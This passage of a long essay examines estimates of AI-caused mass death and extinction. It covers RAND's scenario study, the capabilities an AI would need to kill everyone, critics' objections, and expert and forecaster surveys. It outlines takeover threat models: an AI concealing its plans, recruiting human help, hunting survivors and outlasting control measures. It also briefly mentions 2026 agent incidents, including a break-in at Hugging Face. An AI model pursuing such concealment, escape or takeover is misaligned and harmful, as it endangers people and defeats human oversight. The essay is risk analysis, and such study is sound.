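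They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. A scenario counted only if it killed every human. They considered only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would try.

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads | Most likely not | People live too far apart, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland |
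| Engineered disease | Plausibly | It could be lethal and widespread enough, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Ordinary climate change, speeded up | No | People would move to new places, even to the poles |
| Deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, with enough gas | No habitable place would remain, but the AI would have to organise industrial production without international monitors stopping it |

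Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without human support after society had collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

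They did not rule out extinction, but thought it would be immensely hard to bring about and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes shutting down AI development, and recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics more closely and investing in AI safety research. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

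The study gives good reasons to doubt that a single event would kill everyone, but much less reason to doubt that one could kill a billion people. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Such a disease would not count as an extinction threat under RAND's test, although it would kill about eight billion people.

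Killing a billion people would also require less of an AI than causing extinction. The AI would not need extinction as its objective, since it might kill that many to win a conflict or as a side effect of something else. It also would not have to keep operating after society collapsed, because it could leave the survivors alone. It would still need control of the physical means and probably some human help. RAND's team was studying extinction when it used the phrase "very hard", so the phrase is not a verdict on the easier task of killing a billion people.

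### Means that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares would object to RAND's method. They argue that a far more capable opponent would find means that its victims could not foresee, so a list of known threats cannot show that people are safe. A person quoted by Gizmodo Australia makes the same point in general terms, saying that you can predict the outcome of a process without predicting any of the steps. For example, a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make.

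The objection is fair, because RAND's three threats are the ones people already know about. A committee that met in 1900 to list every way of destroying a city would have left out the atomic bomb, however careful its members were.

But the chess example works partly because both players start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster with only a king cannot win. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, makes a similar point in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* He thinks the story of the AI that turns the planet into paperclips confuses intelligence with power. He says factories on that scale would need planning permission, opponents would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers.

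Walsh's protesters could stop an AI only if it worked in the open. An AI planning a takeover would have strong reason not to seek permission, and the agents of July 2026 didn't ask for it. Walsh's argument is stronger if the plan requires a lot of building, since factories, mines and power stations are hard to hide. Gruetzemacher also relies on physical limits. He doesn't expect people to outsmart a superintelligence, and proposes safeguards it can't get round, such as manual switches for cutting the power.

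The chess argument is therefore strong for an AI that already controls laboratories, robots and money, but weak for one that has only a few stolen login details. It is also almost impossible to test in advance, because no list of defences can cover a weapon that nobody has thought of.

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, makes a different objection, about timing. RAND assumes that people could still stop the AI, so it has to hide its actions long enough to succeed. The Observatory thinks the killing could come after people had permanently lost control. An AI with that much power could order some people to kill others, and past genocides have shown that this doesn't require advanced technology. It would also have billions of years to carry out its plan, so a village that could isolate itself from an epidemic for two years could not outlast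 the AI.

This deals with RAND's isolated communities, but it assumes most of what RAND's team thought would be difficult. An AI in a position to govern the world has already gained control of physical systems and secured human help. Yudkowsky has suggested two reasons why such an AI would kill everyone. It might want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, or it might kill them as a side effect, for example by building so many fusion power plants that the oceans boiled.

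The second reason also casts doubt on RAND's first condition. An AI that boiled the oceans to get more electricity would kill people knowingly, even though extinction was not its objective. RAND's condition holds for a weak AI that has to plan an attack carefully, but a powerful AI might cause extinction just by being indifferent to it.

### Who would be left alive

Most disasters leave survivors because nothing is hunting them. A virus runs out of people to infect when they stay apart, and a war usually ends when one side gives up or the weapons run out. Armstrong argued in 2015 that an opponent that plans could hunt down the survivors. This may be why the median estimate in the Oxford survey was the same for AI killing a billion people as for AI causing human extinction.

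An AI that plans ahead might also have good reason to stop killing early, or never to start. If people still run the power stations and make the chips, killing them would cut off the power and hardware it needs. It would do better to keep people working, at least until it has robots that can maintain the power stations, mine the materials and build more robots.

An AI's need for human workers protects against extinction much better than it protects against a billion deaths. Such an AI would be unlikely to need all eight billion people, and it might kill a large number to frighten the rest or to end resistance. While AI depends on people, a billion deaths could therefore be considerably more likely than extinction, and the gap should narrow as machines take over the work. The Oxford respondents may have been imagining a superintelligence that no longer needed human workers.

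The protection also fails if the AI, like some of the agents at Hugging Face, will give up its own survival for its goal. Losing its power supply would not deter such a system if it could reach its goal first.

### Losing power without dying

Gruetzemacher notes that an irreversible loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. He expects the possible futures to range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and to be permanent. People might live comfortably under such a system but have no more say in its decisions than farm animals have. An AI might let them live because it still needed them, because its makers had given it some concern for them, or because killing them would not be worth the effort.

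In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* expects that people could lose all power and die out, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually.

A set of 100 hypothetical cases of lost control shows how the measures can give different results. In these cases, humanity recovers fully whenever people regain control.

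| Outcome | Cases | At least a billion dead | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People regain control, with fewer than a billion dead | 50 | No | No | No |
| People regain control, with at least a billion dead | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| People lose power for good, with fewer than a billion dead | 25 | No | No | Yes |
| People lose power for good, with at least a billion dead and some survivors | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
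| Everyone dies | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total that count** | **100** | **25** | **10** | **40** |

A forecaster who accepted these shares and saw a 10% chance of losing control would put the chance of a billion deaths at 2.5%, extinction at 1% and an existential catastrophe at 4%. Scribner writes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. On these invented figures, the forecaster could report a chance of doom of 1% or 4%, depending on the definition.

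### Scenarios in the press

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the headlines, the Associated Press described the scenarios that researchers discuss most: nuclear war, biological weapons, runaway AI and a takeover of the internet. Claims Journal, an insurance news service, ran the article as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

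The first two scenarios are mostly about misuse. The reporters write that, for many AI researchers, the danger in the nuclear case is that people will use AI to wipe out their adversaries. The reporters cite RAND's judgement that strict safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access. On biological weapons, they describe how Anthropic blocked a request for help with research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. In RAND's own scenario for an attack with a new pathogen, people oversaw the attack and carried it out.

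Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). This could be a true case of rogue AI, and it is close to what agents had already attempted on a small scale. But Amodei described the potential damage as billions of dollars, which is far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, and did not give a number of deaths. A takeover that cut off electricity or water would kill people, and the number of deaths would depend mainly on how long the outage lasted.

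That leaves runaway AI as the only one of the four in which a system kills everyone for reasons of its own. The article illustrates it with Bostrom's paperclip example but doesn't explain how the system would kill people. Coxon wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity. The article also quotes Bostrom's 2003 warning about a "false utopia", in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to their flourishing. That outcome need not involve mass death.

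Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the reporters that the arguments were science fiction, appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking" and helped AI companies recruit. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball similarly argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that critics should challenge how it frames the subject instead of arguing over probabilities. Franzen is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others.

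Guerrero-Saade and Ball give reasons to distrust the people giving the warning, and companies do gain from seeming to handle something immensely powerful. But Yudkowsky was making the argument long before these companies existed, so their motives can't be its source. Franzen is concerned about a different danger, and both could be real. The better criticism, which Coxon partly concedes, is that without a described route from escape to mass death, nobody can check whether the route is feasible or work out how to block it.

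Walsh arranged five scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise, and argued that this was also the order from least to most probable. But precision is a poor guide to probability, because each detail added to a scenario makes that exact scenario less likely. A vague danger is harder to assess, so an honest estimate of it should have a wide range.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

Records of past disasters are of limited help. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, stresses that the whole subject is deeply uncertain. Even so, several observable developments would justify changing the estimate.

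Robots would make the most difference to the chance of extinction. If companies built power stations, mines and chip factories that could run and repair themselves for years without people, an AI would lose its best reason for keeping people alive. The chance of a billion deaths depends more on access to weapons. It would rise if a nuclear power let AI into its launch decisions, or if agents in tests could recruit people for dangerous work and keep it secret for months. It should fall if experiments on increasingly capable models kept supporting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of AI persuasion.

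Governments could also lower the risk directly. A realistic exercise in which they isolated an escaped system within hours, without cutting off hospitals or food supplies, would be good evidence that people could survive the measures used to stop it. Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations might deter an AI by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed. Stores of food and medicine, backup power and better monitoring of disease would reduce the death toll whether the attacker was a machine or a person.

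An incident in which a rogue AI killed a thousand people would be far more informative about whether one could kill a billion than an AI's proof of a famous theorem, which requires no laboratory, no accomplices and no fight with an army. The incident would show that a system could escape and then kill people, and the following weeks would show whether people could find every copy and shut it down.

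## Estimates since 2012 and how far they can be trusted

No rogue AI has killed anyone, so any estimate of the probability of mass death depends on judgement. Researchers have collected such judgements for half a century. In 1972 Donald Michie, a founder of British AI research, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

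*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes Michie's poll as a forerunner of its own, in which respondents gave percentages instead of adjectives.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume such a machine would exist at some point. Each respondent then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

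| Group | Answers | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 18% |

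The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and those people gave the higher estimates. If each group counted equally, the average would be 14%. The most-cited authors, who mostly do technical work, gave less than half the overall figure.

Respondents also had to assume that the machines would exist. The question has no deadline, doesn't ask about deaths, and covers misuse as well as rogue AI.

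Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked a similar question in surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and paid participants. It received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those it contacted. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

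One of the repeated questions offers the same kind of five-way choice as Müller and Bostrom's, with the worst outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability given to that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

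In 2023 each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

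The mean is over three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Five hypothetical respondents who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 13% and 60% would produce the same two figures. If the last respondent answered 90% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. Quoting the mean therefore gives the most worried respondents much more influence than quoting the median does.

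People who specialise in AI risk give higher numbers. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* lists a 2021 survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. This question is closer to rogue AI than most survey questions are, though the outcome it describes doesn't require anybody to die.

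The 2024 results would come next, but AI Impacts appears not to have released them. Its FAQ still lists them as "coming soon", and they were unpublished in July 2025, when Grace answered a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

More recent surveys have asked about other things, such as policy. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't show how large they think the risk is, because one researcher might want to stop over a 1% risk, while another who sees a 20% risk might think that stopping would only help a less careful competitor.

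### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two kinds of participant, experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part.

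The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that helped others forecast better.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, gives the median estimated probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 as 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

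The groups differed much more about AI. Longterm Wiki puts the median estimate for extinction caused by AI at 3% for experts, nearly eight times the 0.38% for superforecasters. For a catastrophe caused by AI, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 12% for experts and about 2% for superforecasters.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" in the long run, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Mean 18% |
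| 2016, AI Impacts | 352 AI authors | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Median 5% |
| 2021, risk specialists | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | Median 30% |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 AI authors | Same as 2016 | Median 5% |
| 2022, tournament | Experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 12% |
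| 2022, tournament | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median about 2% |
| 2022, tournament | Experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 2022, tournament | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2023, AI Impacts | Nearly all of 2,778 AI authors | Same as 2016 | Median 5% |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 1,321 of the same authors | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
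| 2023, AI Impacts | About a quarter of the same authors | The same, within 100 years | Median 5% |
| 2023, AI Impacts | About a quarter of the same authors | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | Median 10% |
| 2024, AI Impacts | AI authors | Nearly the same questions | Unpublished |
| March 2026, Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a public talk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% band before the talk and 60–80% after |

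### Next to the billion deaths of 2008

Most of these questions don't specify a number of deaths, so the tournament's catastrophe question is the closest later match for the Oxford survey's question about a billion deaths. The median for superintelligent AI in the 2008 survey was 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate was more than twice as high and the superforecasters' was less than half as high. The comparison doesn't show whether opinion had changed, because as a group the 2008 respondents were neither AI specialists nor proven forecasters.

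The two groups were also asked about different events. The tournament's threshold was about 200 million deaths lower and its question covered any AI, and both differences should raise its estimates. Its five-year limit should lower them, since a conflict that killed a billion people evenly over 20 years would count in the 2008 survey but not in the tournament. The tournament's participants also spent months on their forecasts, while the survey's respondents filled in a questionnaire at a conference in Oxford.

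The more striking change is in how people expected an AI disaster to end. The Oxford medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were equal. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about a fifth. Ratios of medians can mislead, but these results suggest that many participants in 2022 imagined AI disasters that many people would survive. They would probably have rejected Armstrong's argument that an AI able to bring down civilisation would also kill the survivors.

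### Why the argument changed so few minds

Longterm Wiki records that few participants changed their views, despite months of debate. One reason is that the forecasters who were most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed about later decades, so they could not soon check who was right.

Experts and superforecasters may still disagree widely after accepting the same evidence. Suppose an expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% agree that a new discovery is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, both should multiply their odds by ten, which moves the expert to about 24% and the superforecaster to about 3.7%. The gap in percentage points grows even though both have taken the discovery fully into account. Discussion can resolve only disagreements about what the evidence means,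 and much of the gap between the two groups may have come from their starting points.

A less flattering explanation is that people may look for evidence that confirms their opinion when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. This fits the forecasts of the strongest believers in AI risk, which were unusually extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. These believers also expected other people's long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were.

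The organisers scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, because forecasts for 2100 cannot yet be checked. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk, according to Longterm Wiki. This is some evidence that they understood the other side, but predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting whether humanity will survive.

### Underestimating AI progress

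By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
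| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters underestimated it more, giving each of the four results less than half the probability that the experts did. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so each group's errors were not independent.

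The other questions don't support the conclusion that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology, for instance. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

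A mistake about AI progress mainly affects the estimated chance that dangerous machines will exist. If a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving such machines only a 25% chance of existing by 2100, then becoming certain that they would exist, and changing nothing else, would raise the estimate fourfold to about 1.5%, half the experts' figure. To reach 3%, the forecaster would also have to change their mind about control or deaths. Faster progress could leave less time to work on control, but the forecaster would have to judge that separately.

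More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result may discredit one group's view of AI progress, but human survival until 2030 will hardly test the extinction estimates. If each group had spread its estimate evenly over the years to 2100, experts would expect about a 0.3% chance of extinction by AI in the first eight years, and superforecasters about 0.04%. Survival until 2030 would therefore favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only about 1.003.

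A good record on short-term questions is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction than it sounds. Forecasters improve when events regularly prove them right or wrong, and nobody has had that practice with extinction. Skilled forecasters also don't all agree about AI. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one reader compared the superforecasters with Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, who had given much higher estimates of the risk from AI. The reader speculated that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and knew more about the technology, but acknowledged having no firm basis for this and that the two groups had answered questions that were hard to compare.

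### A few words can double the answer

In the 2023 survey, the estimate for rogue AI was inconsistent with the estimate for AI in general. Grace and colleagues got a median of 5% when they asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% when they asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents were not systematically different.

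The likely explanation is that people can imagine a disaster more easily when they are told how it would happen. This effect is closely related to the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008. The compiler of a risk list can therefore make AI seem more dangerous just by describing it in more detail than the other entries.

Offering a fixed set of outcomes may have a similar effect. Someone with no firm opinion can divide 100% fairly evenly among the options, giving about 20% to each of five. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave average answers of 24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%, the last for existential catastrophe. A questionnaire with ten outcomes, only one of them an existential catastrophe, might well have produced a much lower figure than 18%, although the answers could also be considered judgements that happen to lie near 20%. The most-cited authors spread their answers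 less evenly, giving 40% to "on balance good" and 8% to catastrophe.

Respondents also read the same words differently. In the 2021 survey of risk specialists, one person gave a 50% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. That answer used a broad reading, which included worlds in which nobody ever built very capable AI. The respondent added that a narrower reading would make it more like 15%.

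Other survey questions don't call for a probability. IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* reports that 36% of researchers in one survey agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Some who disagreed wrote that they would have accepted milder wording. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not name an apocalypse. This is compatible with a 5% median, because a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

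AI Impacts acknowledges the objection that people who rarely work with probabilities might write a small number such as 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. Superforecasters are used to distinguishing between small probabilities, which may explain part of the gap between their 0.38% and the AI researchers' 5%.

### Who takes part

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of people who believe in existential risk, and argued that this framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many researchers declined for this reason, the survey would overstate the profession's concern.

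AI Impacts ran what it calls a tiny informal poll, which suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. The group doubts that the true share is so high. Even if it were, those people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited, since 85% did not take part. If they had all answered zero and the other non-respondents had answered like the people who took part, the median for everyone invited would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the published results, which is 5%, the same as the published median.

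Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so campaigners are unlikely to have produced the result. It also means many of the answers came from people who had, at most, talked about the subject a few times. A researcher can know how to train a neural network without knowing how governments would respond to an escaped one, or how many people would die.

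A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the talk. Their question was almost the same as the general one from 2023, except that it told people to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer among 89 people was already in the 40–60% band before the talk. People who dislike the book's argument had little reason to attend.

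After a 13-minute talk and about 50 minutes of discussion, the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. An hour with one speaker moved the newcomers more than months of debate had moved the tournament's experts and superforecasters. The survey shows that a newcomer's estimate may not last, but it doesn't show whether these newcomers learned something important or knew too little to resist a persuasive talk.

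### Whether the estimates have risen

In surveys, AI researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise between 2016 and 2023. AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI venues almost the same question three times, and the median answer was 5% each time. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of the earlier two, but the wider pool gave similar answers.

The median could have hidden a change, because people tend to give round numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page by the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign, reports that 48% of the 738 respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The median was still 5%. If about 15 more people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%, and newspapers could have reported a dramatic increase in alarm.

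The share of people who gave at least 10% is therefore a useful check. In 2023 it ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. For the repeated question it can't have been above 50%, because the median answer was still 5%. So the share rose by at most two percentage points and may have fallen by as many as ten.

Researchers did change their forecasts of when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. In 2022 they gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, and a year later they gave it an even chance by 2047. Answers to the repeated risk question could not reflect this change, because respondents had to assume that such machines would exist. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of disaster at 5% if the machines exist, and raises the chance that they will exist by 2050 from 30% to 60%. The researcher's implied estimate of the risk from machines that exist by 2050 doubles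 from 1.5% to 3%, but the survey answer stays at 5%.

Public warnings have become more prominent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views and that millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. Some individuals have also raised their estimates, including Carlsmith and probably Christiano. But if ten well-known researchers among the 2,778 in the 2023 survey had raised their estimates from 5% to 50%, the mean would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the median would almost certainly not have changed.

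The views of AI researchers as a group in late 2026 are unknown. The latest published survey in the series dates from October 2023, nearly three years before the break-in at Hugging Face. There are signs that opinion has shifted in other professions. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of American national security professionals published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, found that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the highest level they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Many said they had revised their predictions in the previous few months, and the survey closed before the summer's incidents. The missing 2024 results for AI researchers would also predate those incidents, so measuring how the incidents affected researchers' views would take a new survey with the old questions.

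## What later rankings count as AI risk

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to human health in this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that two of them have "extinction potential", and Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) identifies these as nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. covered the list under the headline *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (McIntyre, 2026). *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) shortened the threat to "malicious AI", which describes the AI itself as malicious rather than the people using it.

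The commission's entry was about people who use AI to do harm. Its members also thought that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Anyone who read only the headlines could easily conclude, mistakenly, that doctors now rank rogue AI first. Readers could misinterpret several other recent rankings in the same way, because their compilers use "AI" for a much wider group of dangers than rogue AI.

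### Eighth, thirtieth and fifth

The World Economic Forum's 2026 report gives AI three different places, one for each period it covers.

| Period | What respondents did | Place of AI among 33 risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis | 8th, with 4% of votes |
| To 2028 | Scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 | 30th |
| To 2036 | Scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 | 5th |

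About 50 people, or 4% of the 1,302 respondents, were enough to put AI in eighth place. The other two places come from simple averages, so a few dozen worried respondents could not have raised AI's position much. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may have ranked AI low over two years because they thought the harm was still distant, or because they counted it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

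The second reason is plausible because of how the World Economic Forum divides its list. Misinformation, cyber insecurity and online harms each have their own entry, and the entry for unemployment includes jobs lost to automation. The remaining AI risks fall under "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the Forum defines as "intended or unintended negative consequences" of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Most of the list's 33 definitions include examples, but this one doesn't. It is broad enough to cover both a biased hiring program and human extinction, though it doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

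The Forum also asked respondents which risks were likely to trigger which others. Misinformation and cyber insecurity were among the risks they linked most closely to AI, which suggests that many had familiar harms in mind. However, loss of control was not on the list, so they could not have linked AI to it. Business people made up 38% of the sample and academics 24%. The Forum collected their answers in August and September 2025, more than nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

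A separate Forum survey asked more than 11,000 business executives to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries, including Germany and Kuwait, and was in the top five in 20. The German executives were probably thinking about their industries, although the survey did not ask for reasons.

### Old labels and a climb that did not happen

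The Forum has changed how it labels AI. In its reports of the late 2010s, AI was only an example of "adverse consequences of technological advances", alongside geoengineering and synthetic biology. In 2023 it was one of several "frontier technologies". By 2024 it had its own entry, and the frontier entry now covers technologies such as biotechnology, geoengineering and quantum computing. AI's fifth place can therefore be compared only with its ranks from 2024 onwards. If AI now ranks higher than the old combined entry did, the relabelling alone could be the reason.

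The question about the coming year changed too. In the 2024 edition, respondents chose up to five risks from a separate list of 20, according to the World Economic Forum, and "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second. From 2025 they chose a single risk from the main list, where misinformation has no "AI" in its name, so a worry about fake videos would have counted as an AI risk in 2024 but not in 2025.

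Readers can also mistake a difference between two forecast periods for a change over time. The Forum ranked AI 30th on its two-year list and fifth on its ten-year list, and called this the "largest upward shift" of any risk. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business* reported it as a climb from 30th place "as of last year" to fifth in the latest rankings, but both places come from the same survey. On the ten-year list, AI had moved up one place since the previous edition, from sixth to fifth.

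### Losing influence without a rogue

The Forum's definition leaves out loss of control, but its chapter on AI gives the subject two short paragraphs and calls it "the ultimate threat to societies". Most of the chapter is about lost jobs, loss of purpose, and military use. The two paragraphs describe how power could pass slowly from people to machines within ten years, as agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over what people used to do. The Forum adds that companies that use AI to develop AI may stop understanding their own systems. None of its examples features a system pursuing aims that its operators cannot correct.

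This is close to the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues say that incremental progress could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in ability or an openly hostile machine. Companies have served people partly because they needed workers and customers, and governments partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff loses business to one that replaces them. A government funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. People then have less money and their votes matter less, which makes the next step harder to reverse.

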